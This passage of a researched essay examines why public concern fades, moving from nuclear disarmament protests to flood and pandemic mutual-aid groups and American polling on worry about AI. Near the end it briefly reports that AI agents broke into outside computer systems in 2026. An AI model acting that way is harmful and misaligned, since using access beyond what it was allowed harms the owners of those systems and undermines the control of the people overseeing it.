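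**The danger became harder to see.** Once the tests moved underground, radioactive rain stopped making the news. The government, which had distributed 35 million civil defence booklets in the early 1960s, played down the subject. Novelists and film-makers turned to other themes, so people had even fewer reminders. The timing fits this explanation, but the treaty also largely stopped the two superpowers from producing fallout. Parents who had worried about contaminated milk therefore got most of what they wanted and had good reason to stop campaigning.

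**Nuclear power improved the atom's public image, but it grew too late to have started the decline.** Officials promised cheap electricity and medical wonders, but the programme gathered speed only in the mid-1960s. By 1973 the country had 37 nuclear power plants. The evidence linking nuclear power to the movement is stronger for later years. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* lists radioactive contamination from power plants among the causes of the movement's revival in the late 1970s.

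**Experts took over the subject and sounded reassuring.** In the 1960s nuclear strategy became a specialist field for think-tank analysts, with its own jargon and computer simulations. Their theory of deterrence held that nuclear weapons existed to prevent their own use. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, publicised the theory widely in 1967. This also came too late to explain the empty convention of 1964, but it may have discouraged people from coming back.

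**Nuclear war seems to have lost the public's attention before Vietnam and the student left took its place.** The decline seems to have come during a lull in concern about foreign affairs generally. In the Gallup series that Smith collected, international problems fell from 61% of all the problems people mentioned in December 1962 to 20% in June 1964. They were back up to 53% in February 1965, when the United States began to escalate the Vietnam War in earnest. Boyer's account of activists then moving to the new cause is detailed and convincing. In a 1969 Gallup poll that allowed two or three answers, 63% named Vietnam as one of the country's most important problems and 2% named the danger of nuclear war.

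Activists changed causes before the public did. A student disarmament group at the University of Wisconsin dropped the nuclear issue in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam. When SANE's board met in July 1966, disarmament was item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters, and in 1969 SANE removed the word "Nuclear" from its name.

Many young activists had already fallen out with SANE. In 1960, after a senator claimed that communists had infiltrated it, SANE barred communists from membership, and its student branch broke away. Some of those students later led the New Left, the radical student movement of the 1960s. Todd Gitlin, who helped bring 5,000 students to Washington to protest against nuclear arms in February 1962, was president of Students for a Democratic Society by 1963. Its members kept their politicised identity as activists but now defined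 it by opposition to poverty, racism and American power abroad. They also assumed that the officials they distrusted were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war. Their organisers in poor neighbourhoods found that residents cared far more about rubbish collection than about the arms race.

### Psychic numbing

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton proposed an explanation that does not depend on events. He interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and concluded that they had kept going by shutting down their feelings, which he called "psychic numbing". He argued that people who merely live under the threat of nuclear war do the same. In his view, people normally cope with death by expecting something of themselves to live on, such as their children or their work. A nuclear war would destroy that too, so they push the knowledge away to carry on with daily life. The feelings they suppress are about their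 own future, unlike in the numbness to large numbers of victims that researchers have studied in charitable giving.

Surveys suggest that the puzzle Lifton wanted to explain is real. In a Pittsburgh survey that Fiske describes, people put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three on average. By 1983 about 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving one as poor. These answers imply that the typical respondent saw a nearly one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear war. Fiske points out that a cancer patient with those odds would probably be very upset, yet most people said they seldom worried about the bomb, and hardly any did anything about it.

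If numbing is the reason, people should be distressed under the surface. Some therapists found such distress in their patients, but people who choose a therapist known for peace activism are not typical. The Cuban missile crisis allowed a fairer test. Researchers from the National Opinion Research Center had interviewed residents of two Illinois communities in the spring of 1962, and they reinterviewed 547 of them between 27 October and 4 November.

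| Measure | Spring 1962 | Missile crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week | 27% | 65% |
| Had thought about death | 37% | 29% |
| Very happy | 23% | 28% |
| Average score for negative feelings | 5.7 | 5.8 |

Only about 4% had changed their routine in a way related to safety or survival. Smith concludes that the public was neither panicked nor traumatised. However, the two governments settled the crisis on 28 October, so many of these people probably answered after the worst had passed.

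The numbing theory is hard to test because both distress and calm would confirm it. A supporter could say, for example, that people who think more about the bomb and less about death fit the theory. There is better evidence for the milder claim that some people avoid the subject on purpose. In one survey that Fiske cites, people were much less likely to say they put nuclear war out of their minds after seeing a film about it. This does not establish Lifton's claim that the threat had changed their whole personality. Boyer adds that numbing by itself cannot explain why Americans protested in 1960, stopped in 1964 and began again in 1980.

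Fiske offers a simpler explanation, that people did nothing because they did not think they could make a difference. Anti-nuclear activists held only slightly stronger views than everyone else. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war often, usually for several minutes a day, and in believing that citizens could prevent it. They were also more likely to have friends and relatives who supported their activism. These studies are correlational, and people may well have become more confident because they joined a campaign. But Fiske's explanation does not depend on hidden feelings, and it is consistent with the arithmetic of the 5-pence protest.

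### A proposal that fitted on a ballot

The second movement grew out of an idea simple enough for anyone to judge. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, had started out as a typist at a peace research institute. According to a history from Macmillan, she learned there that talks on a full test ban had broken down because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow three, and she wondered why they had not settled on five.

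In December 1979 Forsberg urged American peace groups to unite behind a "freeze", in which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Several of these groups had been asking the United States to stop first. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts her argument that most Americans would agree if the demand applied to both sides. Later polls found that people supported a mutual freeze but not a unilateral one. A freeze would not have removed any existing weapons, but people could form an opinion on it without understanding technical details such as missile accuracy.

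Supporters in western Massachusetts put a nuclear freeze on the ballot in November 1980, before the national leaders thought they were ready, and won in 59 of 62 towns. Ronald Reagan won the presidency on the same day after promising to increase military spending. Over the next year or so, the new administration frightened many people. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in April 1982 that officials' "bizarre rhetoric about nuclear war" had helped create the conditions for a popular revolt.

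In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. On 12 June, an estimated 750,000 to one million people rallied in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament, according to the International Disarmament Institute. It was the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, about 18 million people voted, 60% of them in favour.

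Congress was harder to persuade. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in 1982, then passed one by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that the resolution was non-binding and that Reagan's supporters had weakened it just before the vote. Their amendment would end a freeze unless arms reductions followed within a set time. The Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar resolution.

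### Methodists, nurses and town meetings

Supporters of the freeze took resolutions to organisations they already belonged to, and the campaign did not ask most of them to become peace activists. Wittner lists endorsements from the Roman Catholic Church, the United Methodist Church, the Synagogue Council of America, the American Nurses Association, the National Education Association and the Young Women's Christian Association, among others. Twenty-five national labour unions also endorsed the freeze, as had more than 370 city councils by November 1983. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group from the first movement, warned the public about the effects of a nuclear war.

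A town meeting puts the freeze to everyone in the hall, including people whom no campaigner would have approached. People could also support it as Methodists, nurses or Vermonters, without feeling that they were joining the left. The leaders worked to keep the campaign from being seen as left-wing, and chose St Louis for their headquarters over offers from peace groups on the East Coast.

These broad foundations probably also protected the campaign against attacks. In 1982 Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate it, which would have made its supporters part of an enemy outgroup. The Federal Bureau of Investigation found no evidence that the Soviets controlled the campaign. A similar accusation had split SANE in 1960, but it was harder to make people suspicious of their own bishop or school administrators.

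Nobody seems to have measured how strongly supporters identified with these groups, so the role of identity is inferred from the campaign's methods. An endorsement by a national organisation is also weak evidence of its members' views. Most supporters did something fairly easy. About 10.7 million people voted for the freeze and 2.3 million signed its petitions, while at most a million went to the rally. A church can also move on to another cause, and members who joined the campaign through it may then have no other reason to continue.

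### Nuclear war on television

In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. Officials, campaigners and psychologists argued beforehand about how it would affect the public, and dozens of researchers surveyed people to find out.

Fiske reviewed their work and found one clear effect, that people thought about nuclear war more, though this faded after several weeks. People who had not seen the film also reported thinking more about nuclear war, so the cause was apparently the publicity and discussion around the film rather than the drama itself. Viewers became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own chances after an attack. Some also worried more for at least a couple of weeks.

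The film did not measurably change what people thought about arms control or defence spending, how likely they considered a nuclear war, or whether they believed they could influence the government. The White House did not receive a flood of calls or letters. People did contact anti-nuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

Because 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, the film had few people left to persuade. Still, the results are consistent across studies with different samples and questions, though much of the research was unpublished when Fiske reviewed it. In 1970, researchers showed students an earlier film about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which also made them more anxious but did not change their policy preferences. Neither film told viewers what they could do.

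### Why the freeze faded

Support for the freeze was steady through the movement's peak. Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour, virtually unchanged from 1982. But news coverage dropped quickly after 1983, and by the late 1980s the campaign had largely disappeared from public view. It therefore seems to have faded more because people paid less attention and became less active than because they changed their minds.

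Fear of nuclear war declined over the decade. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993) cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989. The paper also found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war in 1990 were less likely to save money, after controlling for many other characteristics. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the fear could affect private decisions even in people who never joined a protest.

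The timing makes it hard to attribute the movement's decline to a fall in the danger. The movement had been shrinking for years by the time Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, signed his first major arms treaty with Reagan in December 1987. Gallup asked people each year whether they expected the next year to be "troubled", with much international discord. The share who did fell from 55% in late 1983 to 34% in late 1984, rose to 56% in late 1986, and fell to 19% in late 1988. The question covers any sort of international trouble, so it's a rough measure, but the crowds did not return when pessimism rose again in 1986.

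A better explanation for the decline in 1984 is that the danger only seemed to be falling. Reagan had softened his language and opened arms talks, which gave worried people a reason to wait. The campaign had also run out of obvious next steps. It had won its referendums and a vote in the House but lost in the Senate. The Democrats then adopted the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election heavily. Supporters who had joined because they thought the campaign could succeed now had less reason to think so.

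Tiredness probably contributed too, but there is little evidence for it. Peace Magazine describes activists in the mid-1960s who retreated into private life after a decade of struggle. Tiredness is a plausible explanation for organisers, but it can't explain much about the millions of people who had done no more than vote.

### Did it change policy?

Wittner argues that the movement helped bring about the arms agreements of the late 1980s. The White House took it seriously. David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled that colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence programme, and officials set up an interdepartmental group to campaign against it. On 17 April 1982, five weeks after senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn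 1983, amid protests in America and Europe, he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev met leaders of the Western movement and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, doctors and anti-war groups.

There is also a good case against crediting the freeze campaign with the arms cuts that followed. The superpowers never negotiated a freeze, and American voters re-elected the president who opposed it. Some historians, including Paul Lettow, believe that Reagan hated nuclear weapons and would have sought deep cuts anyway. In November 1981, before the freeze became a national issue, he proposed removing medium-range missiles from both sides, which was essentially the deal he signed in 1987. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* notes that until the end of 1981 the White House seemed more concerned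 about protests in Europe than at home. Gorbachev had a troubled economy and good reasons both to cut military spending and to flatter Western peace groups.

There is fairly strong evidence that the freeze movement changed what Reagan said and how soon he was seen to be negotiating. The evidence that it contributed to the treaties is much weaker, because they depended on a Soviet leader whom American voters did not choose. The link to policy is more direct for the first movement, which campaigned against nuclear tests before governments banned most kinds of them, although the shock of the Cuban crisis also pushed governments towards an agreement.

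### What outlasted the fear

The test ban remained in force after the public stopped thinking about it. By 1975, 106 nations had signed it, and no country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980. Other agreements were less durable, such as the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which the United States withdrew from in 2019.

SANE survived its bad years and merged with the freeze campaign in 1987. The merged organisation, now called Peace Action, was still the largest grassroots disarmament group in the United States when Wittner wrote his history of the freeze. SANE's survival probably made the freeze campaign easier to start, although Forsberg and other peace groups did most of the early work.

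The norm against nuclear war has also lasted, at least in words. In January 2022 the five main nuclear powers jointly repeated Reagan's sentence that such a war cannot be won and must never be fought. The following month Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on high alert. Mian (2026) reports that 95 states have signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of them has nuclear weapons. The United Nations has commissioned its first study since the 1980s of the effects of nuclear war.

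Fear of nuclear war can return without reviving a protest movement. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 69% of Americans surveyed in November 2022 were extremely or somewhat concerned about a nuclear war within five years, the highest figure since the survey began in 2018. No American protest on the scale of June 1982 followed.

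## Flooded towns and pandemic mutual-aid groups after the emergency

Neighbours whose houses have flooded often start acting as a group within hours, without a campaign or appointed leaders. Most of these groups fade, as the movements against nuclear weapons did, and researchers have returned to some of the affected places to ask why.

### From common fate to mutual help

John Drury, a social psychologist at the University of Sussex, developed the main account of how such groups form. It begins with common fate, the perception that the same thing is happening to everyone present. Passengers on a train may ignore each other, but if a bomb goes off they are all in the same trouble and start to think of themselves as "us". Each then cares more about the others and expects help from them, so they are more willing to attempt things nobody could do alone, such as carrying an injured person out.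 The account therefore includes both explanations from the laboratory research, changed goals and greater trust.

*Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence on why survivors help each other. In interviews with 21 survivors of emergencies such as the Hillsborough stadium disaster, most of those who had identified strongly with the people around them said they had helped someone, compared with a minority of the others. In a survey of 1,240 survivors of the 2010 earthquake and tsunami in Chile, people who suffered more from the disaster felt a stronger sense of common fate, and those who felt this identified more with other survivors. People who identified more with other survivors gave more emotional support and expected more support, and those who expected more support did more practical work for the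 community. A sense of common fate had no direct link with helping, which suggests that a shared danger leads people to help only if they come to see themselves as a group.

But the Chilean researchers surveyed people only once, after the event, so they assumed the order of the steps. Spending a week clearing rubble with neighbours may well lead someone to identify with them.

### York after the flood

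At Christmas 2015, water almost entered the control room of a flood barrier in York, in northern England. The Environment Agency lifted the barrier to keep control of it, and the river flooded about 350 houses and 157 businesses. Around 250 residents and 25 volunteer groups helped to clean properties, fill sandbags and hand out donations. For *Endurance or decline of emergent groups following a flood disaster* (2020), Ntontis, Drury and colleagues interviewed 19 residents in March 2017, almost 15 months after the flood. Sixteen of them had had their homes flooded. Eleven of the 19 said the sense of togetherness had lasted, and eight said it had not.

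Some of the eight thought the solidarity had ended because the crisis had. One man compared it to the spirit of the Blitz, when Londoners helped each other under German bombing, and said that people band together in a crisis and stop afterwards. Another pointed out that being a flood victim can't be anyone's main identity for long. Some families were home after three months and others after fifteen, so by the summer neighbours no longer shared the problem they had all faced in January.

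Unequal treatment also divided people. A woman from the Gypsy and Traveller community said that during the flood others had seen her community simply as York residents, but that York "became separate again" once people began to move home. Neglect by the authorities had at first brought some residents closer, because they felt nobody was helping any of them. The neglect seems to have become divisive when people thought some groups were getting more help than others.

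Those who still felt part of a community mostly said the flood had bonded them with people who understood it. One woman had lost this feeling, but it partly returned in December 2016, when the river rose again and everyone was talking about it. Some neighbours marked the anniversary by meeting outside for about half an hour with a bottle of champagne. Others mentioned continuing support, such as an unexpected second payment of £200 from a charity, or parents at school asking a displaced woman when she could go home.

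These are residents' own explanations, and people often don't know why their feelings changed. Ntontis and colleagues also warn that community-minded residents may have been more willing to talk to them, and that Britons may draw on a familiar story about the Blitz when describing their experience. *Group processes in community responses to flooding*, Ntontis's doctoral thesis, reports surveys of York residents 8, 15 and 21 months after the flood. Common fate and shared identity both declined, and the link between them weakened. Communication among residents seemed to help maintain the identity. The thesis describes the surveys as cross-sectional, meaning that they compared residents at three dates rather than tracking the same people.

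### Help runs out before the need does

The psychologists Krzysztof Kaniasty and Fran Norris had studied the same decline among people who needed help. In *A Test of the Social Support Deterioration Model in the Context of Natural Disaster* (1993), they used interviews with 222 older people in Kentucky from before and after a severe flood. This design is unusually good because researchers seldom have data on a community from before a disaster. Flood victims came to feel less supported and less connected to others, and this decline accounted for part of the flood's effect on depression.

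Support might deteriorate because a disaster scatters people who used to help each other, and because the helpers are often victims themselves, with their own houses to repair. They also get tired, and the need can exceed what they have to give. If people notice this and stop expecting help, that would break one of the links in Drury's account. Kaniasty and Norris also studied Hurricane Hugo, which hit the south-eastern United States in 1989, and found that help was plentiful but unequal. Black victims and those with less education tended to receive less than others with similar losses.

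A sense of community can outlast the help, however. *Post-traumatic stress disorder, food insecurity, and social capital* followed mothers in Piura, Peru, after floods in 2017. The share who belonged to no local group rose from 44% about three months after the floods to 89% after a year, and support from groups and individuals fell. Yet the share with high "cognitive social capital", roughly trust in others and a feeling of belonging, rose from 42% to 78%. The earlier figures come from only 21 mothers, so the size of these changes is very uncertain. Similarly, the Australian supporters of refugees kept their sympathy better than their intention to act.

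### Four thousand new groups

Drury and Ntontis (2022), in *Case study*, report that people across Britain set up more than 4,000 Covid mutual-aid groups in the spring of 2020. Members mainly shopped for neighbours who had to stay at home. Many had never volunteered before, and the groups tended to be informal, with no constitution.

*Tracking the nature and trajectory of social support in Facebook mutual aid* (Ntontis, Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues, 2022) counted the posts offering or requesting help in 105 pandemic mutual-aid groups.

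| Week in 2020 | Posts about help |
|---|---|
| Second week of March | 290 |
| Fourth week of March | 8,073 |
| Fourth week of April | 2,332 |
| First week of September | 324 |
| Fourth week of October | 858 |
| First week of December | 197 |

Posts fell by 71% in the month after the peak and by 96% by early September. They rose only slightly and briefly in October, around the time of the second lockdown, even though the second wave of infections that autumn renewed the common fate that had created the groups.

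Requests for help fell as steeply as offers, so the drop in offers does not necessarily mean that volunteers lost interest. In the groups that the researchers could still open in July 2021, there were 4,429 offers and 2,391 requests at the height of the first wave, and 359 offers and 203 requests at the height of the second. Both fell by a factor of about 12, and offers exceeded requests throughout. One likely reason is that a pensioner who found a helpful neighbour through Facebook in March could phone him in October instead of posting again. The fall in posts is therefore probably larger than the fall in help, though Ntontis and colleagues also cite reports that the number of volunteers fell after the first wave.

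For *More Than a COVID-19 Response* (2021), Fernandes-Jesus, Mao and colleagues interviewed 32 organisers from 29 mutual-aid groups between September 2020 and January 2021 about how they had kept the groups going. Twenty-three organisers stressed alliances with charities, food banks, pharmacies or other groups. In one case a housing association managed the money for a group that had no legal status. Twenty said they kept in regular contact with volunteers, often through weekly or fortnightly meetings, and 22 said they looked after volunteers, for instance by sharing out work fairly. Seventeen mentioned a sense of belonging to the group, which some organisers deliberately encouraged. Most groups had a small team of leaders rather than a formal chair.

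Organisers also described practical problems that have little to do with identity, but that can halve a group's membership even if everyone cares as much as before. Many volunteers had time only because the government was paying their wages while they could not work, and they left when their jobs resumed. Groups had also borrowed empty community centres for free, and the owners would eventually want the buildings back.

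### Identity and staying involved

In *Can group-based strategies increase community resilience?*, Perach, Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues (2023) tested whether the organisers' methods worked. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 600 volunteers in May 2021 and reached 299 of them again in July and August. Perach and colleagues expected good organising to strengthen identity and support, which would make volunteering a better experience and so keep people involved.

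The data did not support that chain. Three factors in the first survey predicted a stronger intention to continue in the second: feeling responsible for the community (coefficient 0.29), the group's alliances (0.20) and shared decision-making (0.09). Identification with the group did not clearly predict intentions. Instead, people who intended to continue in May identified more with the group by the summer (0.16). This fits the laboratory finding that cooperating changes how people see a group.

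This is evidence against the simple account that identity comes first and keeps people involved, but it is not decisive. Responsibility and identity were closely related in the data, so the model may not have fully separated their effects. Among volunteers with more experience of community work, identification did predict how much time people gave. The interval was only two or three months, and half the sample dropped out. The result for shared decision-making, the weakest of the three, could be due to chance, given how many predictors the researchers tried.

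Some groups lasted much longer by finding other things to do. Perach and colleagues cite a 2022 report that many groups were still active after more than two years, and Drury and Ntontis note that some became charities to get grants. Five years after the first lockdown, Big Issue's *Covid got us all in mutual aid groups* described groups that had moved into flood defence, or that resold Amazon packages to pay for food banks. In these cases, the habit of organising locally outlasted concern about the virus.

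### After a defeat

Mutual-aid volunteers could see that the shopping had arrived, but campaigners often work for years and lose. In *The Volatility of Collective Action* (2020), the University of Queensland social psychologist Winnifred Louis and her colleagues proposed a model of how people respond to such failures. Some stop identifying with the movement and leave, while others stay but change tactics. Defeat can also make people more convinced that the cause is a moral issue and more determined to fight for it. Measuring only the average effect on morale therefore misses much of what failure does, because it can drive some activists out while making others more committed.

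Lizzio-Wilson, Thomas, Louis and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 420 supporters and 420 opponents of same-sex marriage before and after Australia's 2017 postal vote, which the supporters won. Winning united the supporters, while the opponents split into four groups. Some accepted the result and largely gave up, some became moderately less involved, some carried on as before, and some looked for new methods. Those who looked for new methods were generally the most willing to act and to justify radical action. Before the vote, the four groups already differed in how strongly they identified with their side, how effective they thought it was and how angry they were.

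This is rare longitudinal evidence about a real defeat. But a national vote has a clear result on a known date. The American freeze campaign had no such moment after 1984, and supporters of a movement like that may drift away without deciding it has failed.

### Recruiters and organisers

The political scientist Hahrie Han studied what associations do with people after they join. For *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), she compared local chapters that had high levels of activism with matched chapters that had low levels, in two national associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. She distinguishes "mobilising", which means trying to get as many people as possible to do something easy, from "organising", which means training members to take responsibility. For example, a mobiliser emails 10,000 people a petition, while an organiser asks one member to run a meeting,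 discusses how it went, and then asks her to find two others to run the next one.

The most active chapters both mobilised and organised. Mobilising brought in large numbers, and organising produced people who could plan the next campaign themselves. Chapters with low engagement tended either to rely on mobilising alone or to depend on a few "lone wolves", who did everything themselves because it was quicker. Comparing chapters can't fully establish the cause, because keen members are easier to train. In field experiments Han published in 2016, people were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and come to meetings when an association approached them more personally. These results support one part of the argument, but the experiments measured whether people took a next step rather than whether they stayed active for years.

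### The women's movement between its two peaks

Movements need recruits to train as new leaders, but they lack them when their issue is out of fashion. In *Social Movement Continuity* (1989), the sociologist Verta Taylor argued that movements can survive such periods in "abeyance", as small organisations that keep an idea and a network alive. She studied the American women's movement between 1945 and the mid-1960s, when many people assumed it no longer existed.

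The National Woman's Party kept campaigning for an Equal Rights Amendment to the Constitution. Many of its members had joined during the fight for the vote, which American women won in 1920, and had organised their lives around the cause and their friendships with each other. Its leadership was centralised, and it was hard for outsiders to join. When feminism revived in the 1960s, the party could offer the new activists contacts, experience and a goal that they later adopted.

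These features are nearly the opposite of those that made the freeze campaign large. A closed circle of old friends can tolerate decades without success because its members still get companionship and purpose from it. But the party's members were mostly white, well-off and ageing, and it attracted few young women. The practices that keep a group alive in a quiet period may therefore make it worse at growing when the public becomes interested again. Taylor relied on archives and interviews about one movement, so it is unclear how often this happens.

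### Exhaustion

Small groups of dedicated people also take on heavy workloads. Of the 32 mutual-aid organisers, 22 described an immense amount of work, especially in the first lockdown. One had worked 12-hour days, seven days a week, for six or seven weeks before she and a colleague each appointed a deputy. In interviews by Chen and Gorski (2015), American human rights and social justice activists who had burnt out often blamed a culture of self-sacrifice, in which looking after oneself seemed selfish.

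But Perach and colleagues found that more exhausted volunteers gave more time later (0.23), and that giving more time also led to more exhaustion (0.12). The link between exhaustion and later involvement appeared mainly among experienced volunteers, perhaps because they are committed enough to keep going when tired, or because they do jobs that nobody else will take. Two or three months is also too short to rule out a later collapse in involvement. Chen and Gorski chose people who had already burnt out, so their interviews can't show how many exhausted activists leave. Burnout clearly harms the people who experience it, but the evidence that it is a main cause of decline is weaker than is often assumed.

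### Practices with good and bad evidence

Experiments on keeping people involved are scarce. In one of the better ones, Gerber, Green and Shachar (2003) randomly chose people in New Haven, Connecticut, to receive visits or letters encouraging them to vote in 1998. Those people were also more likely to vote the following year, which suggests that doing something once makes people more likely to do it again. There is much less evidence for the value of "small wins". The psychologist Karl Weick argued in a 1984 essay that people facing a huge problem do better to pursue a series of modest, achievable results, but he supported this with examples rather than a test.

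| Practice | Type of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings | Mostly interviews | In the longitudinal survey, group communication predicted intentions only among volunteers with more political experience |
| Roles and training | Comparison of chapters, with experiments on a personal approach | The experiments did not test years of training |
| Commemoration | Interviews only | A few residents in one city |
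| Small wins | An essay, and interviews in which organisers described their achievements | Successful groups have more wins to describe |
| Recurring commitments | An experiment on voting, and records of monthly donors | Voting is easy, and payments continue by default |
| Links to institutions | Longitudinal survey and interviews | Two or three months, with half the sample lost |

Most of this research is also biased towards groups that survived. Taylor studied a party that lasted. Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues recruited organisers by asking for their views on how groups endure, and organisers whose groups had already collapsed had less reason to reply. When Ntontis and colleagues returned to their 105 Facebook groups in July 2021, 11 had closed their pages and the researchers could no longer access another 11.

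Researchers can't tell whether weekly meetings helped mutual-aid groups survive unless they also study groups that closed. If 80% of all groups met weekly and the meetings made no difference, about 80% of the surviving groups would have met weekly, and their organisers might sincerely credit the meetings with keeping the group together. But about 80% of the closed groups would have met weekly too. Websites listed over 4,000 groups in the spring of 2020, so researchers could still draw a sample that includes the failures, if they can find the people who ran them.

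## Public worry about AI since 2023

Worry about AI has lasted much longer than the surge in donations after the Kurdi photograph or the rush of posts in British mutual-aid groups. In the United States, it jumped between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023 and was just as high in June 2026. But the best surveys ask about AI in general, so it is harder to say how fear of extinction or of losing control of AI has changed.

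### A jump and a plateau

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the results.

| Pew survey | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
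| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2026 survey covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points, according to Pew Research Center (2026). If the earlier surveys were about as precise, the margin for a change between any two of them is

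√(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points.

The 14-point rise in 2023 is far too large to be due to chance, but each change since then is small enough that it could be. After June 2024, Pew began interviewing some people by phone instead of everyone online, with slightly adapted questions, but this is unlikely to have much effect on these results.

A bigger problem is that the question measures concern only relative to excitement. Someone who was equally excited and concerned in 2021 but has since lost interest in AI would now count as more concerned than excited, even if they worry no more than before. The share of people who were more excited than concerned halved between 2021 and 2026, so some of the rise in measured concern may reflect lost enthusiasm.

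Concern has kept rising among young people despite the overall plateau. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years, while concern among those under 30 kept climbing and reached 55% in 2026. In the 2023 survey, it was 42% for people under 30 and 61% for those aged 65 and over, according to America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the adult population, so their 13-point rise adds about 2.6 points to the total. Since the total did not change, concern among people aged 30 and over, who were more worried in 2023, must have fallen by about three points on average.

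### Young people and jobs

Gallup's series with Bentley University shows that opinion about AI can soften. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's figure fell by only two points between 2023 and 2025. One possible reason for the difference is that Gallup asks people to judge AI's effect on society, whereas Pew asks how they feel. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work may decide that AI does equal amounts of harm and good and still feel uneasy about it.

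Young people account for much of the recent increase in both series, and they have become more pessimistic about jobs too.

| Question | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup, ages 18–29) | 36% (2025) | 47% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs within 10 years (Gallup, ages 18–29) | 62% (2025) | 75% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs within 20 years (Pew, under 30) | 61% (2024) | 73% |
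| AI will lead to fewer jobs within 20 years (Pew, all adults) | 64% (2024) | 71% |
| Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly (Gallup, ages 18–29) | 30% (2025) | 20% |

People about to look for their first job have an obvious reason to worry about this, and they share something like the common fate that brought flood victims together. But Gallup and Pew measured opinions about AI, not whether young people see themselves as a group that AI is harming, so these figures don't show that a shared identity is forming.

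Unlike concern about climate change, concern about AI does not yet seem to be concentrated in one American party. Gallup found that Republicans trusted businesses' use of AI more than other political groups did, but their trust also fell the most over one year, from 41% to 35%.

Pollsters can get very different results in the same year. In 2025, when Pew found five times as many concerned Americans as excited ones, Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found slightly more excitement than concern, 36% against 33%. In Fathom's polling, excitement had risen four points since 2024 and concern three, while the share who felt both equally had fallen seven. This suggests that some people with mixed feelings had become mainly excited and others mainly concerned. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *What does the public think about AI*, results in this field depend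 heavily on how pollsters frame questions, whom they ask and when. That is a good reason to trust changes within one survey series more than the levels reported in any series.

There is less survey evidence from outside the United States, and although international surveys are useful for comparing countries, they don't yet form a series like the American one. The Centre for the Governance of AI helped to survey 13,350 people in ten European countries and the United States in January and February 2023. In both Europe and the United States, more people "totally agreed" that AI needs careful management than about five years earlier, so Europeans were becoming more cautious before the best-known public warnings. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries, including several in Europe, in early 2025. According to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*, people who were more excited than concerned were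 not the largest group in any of them. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a similar mix of concern and excitement in Pew's next international survey, which covered 37 countries, along with pessimism about jobs and inequality.

### Readings around the statements and incidents

Well-known people have issued several public warnings about AI since 2023. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. That May, the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks)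 until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into outside computer systems. In September, the heads of some AI laboratories called for slower development. Of the survey questions covered here, only Pew's was asked both before and after more than one of these events.

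| Event | Before | Soon after | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter and extinction statement, March and May 2023 | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (July–August 2023) | 51% (August 2024) |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 50% (June 2025) | No Pew survey | 52% (June 2026) |
| Disclosures about break-ins by AI agents, July to September 2026 | 52% (June 2026) | None published by Pew | Too early |
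| Laboratory heads' calls to slow down, September 2026 | 52% (June 2026) | None published by Pew | Too early |

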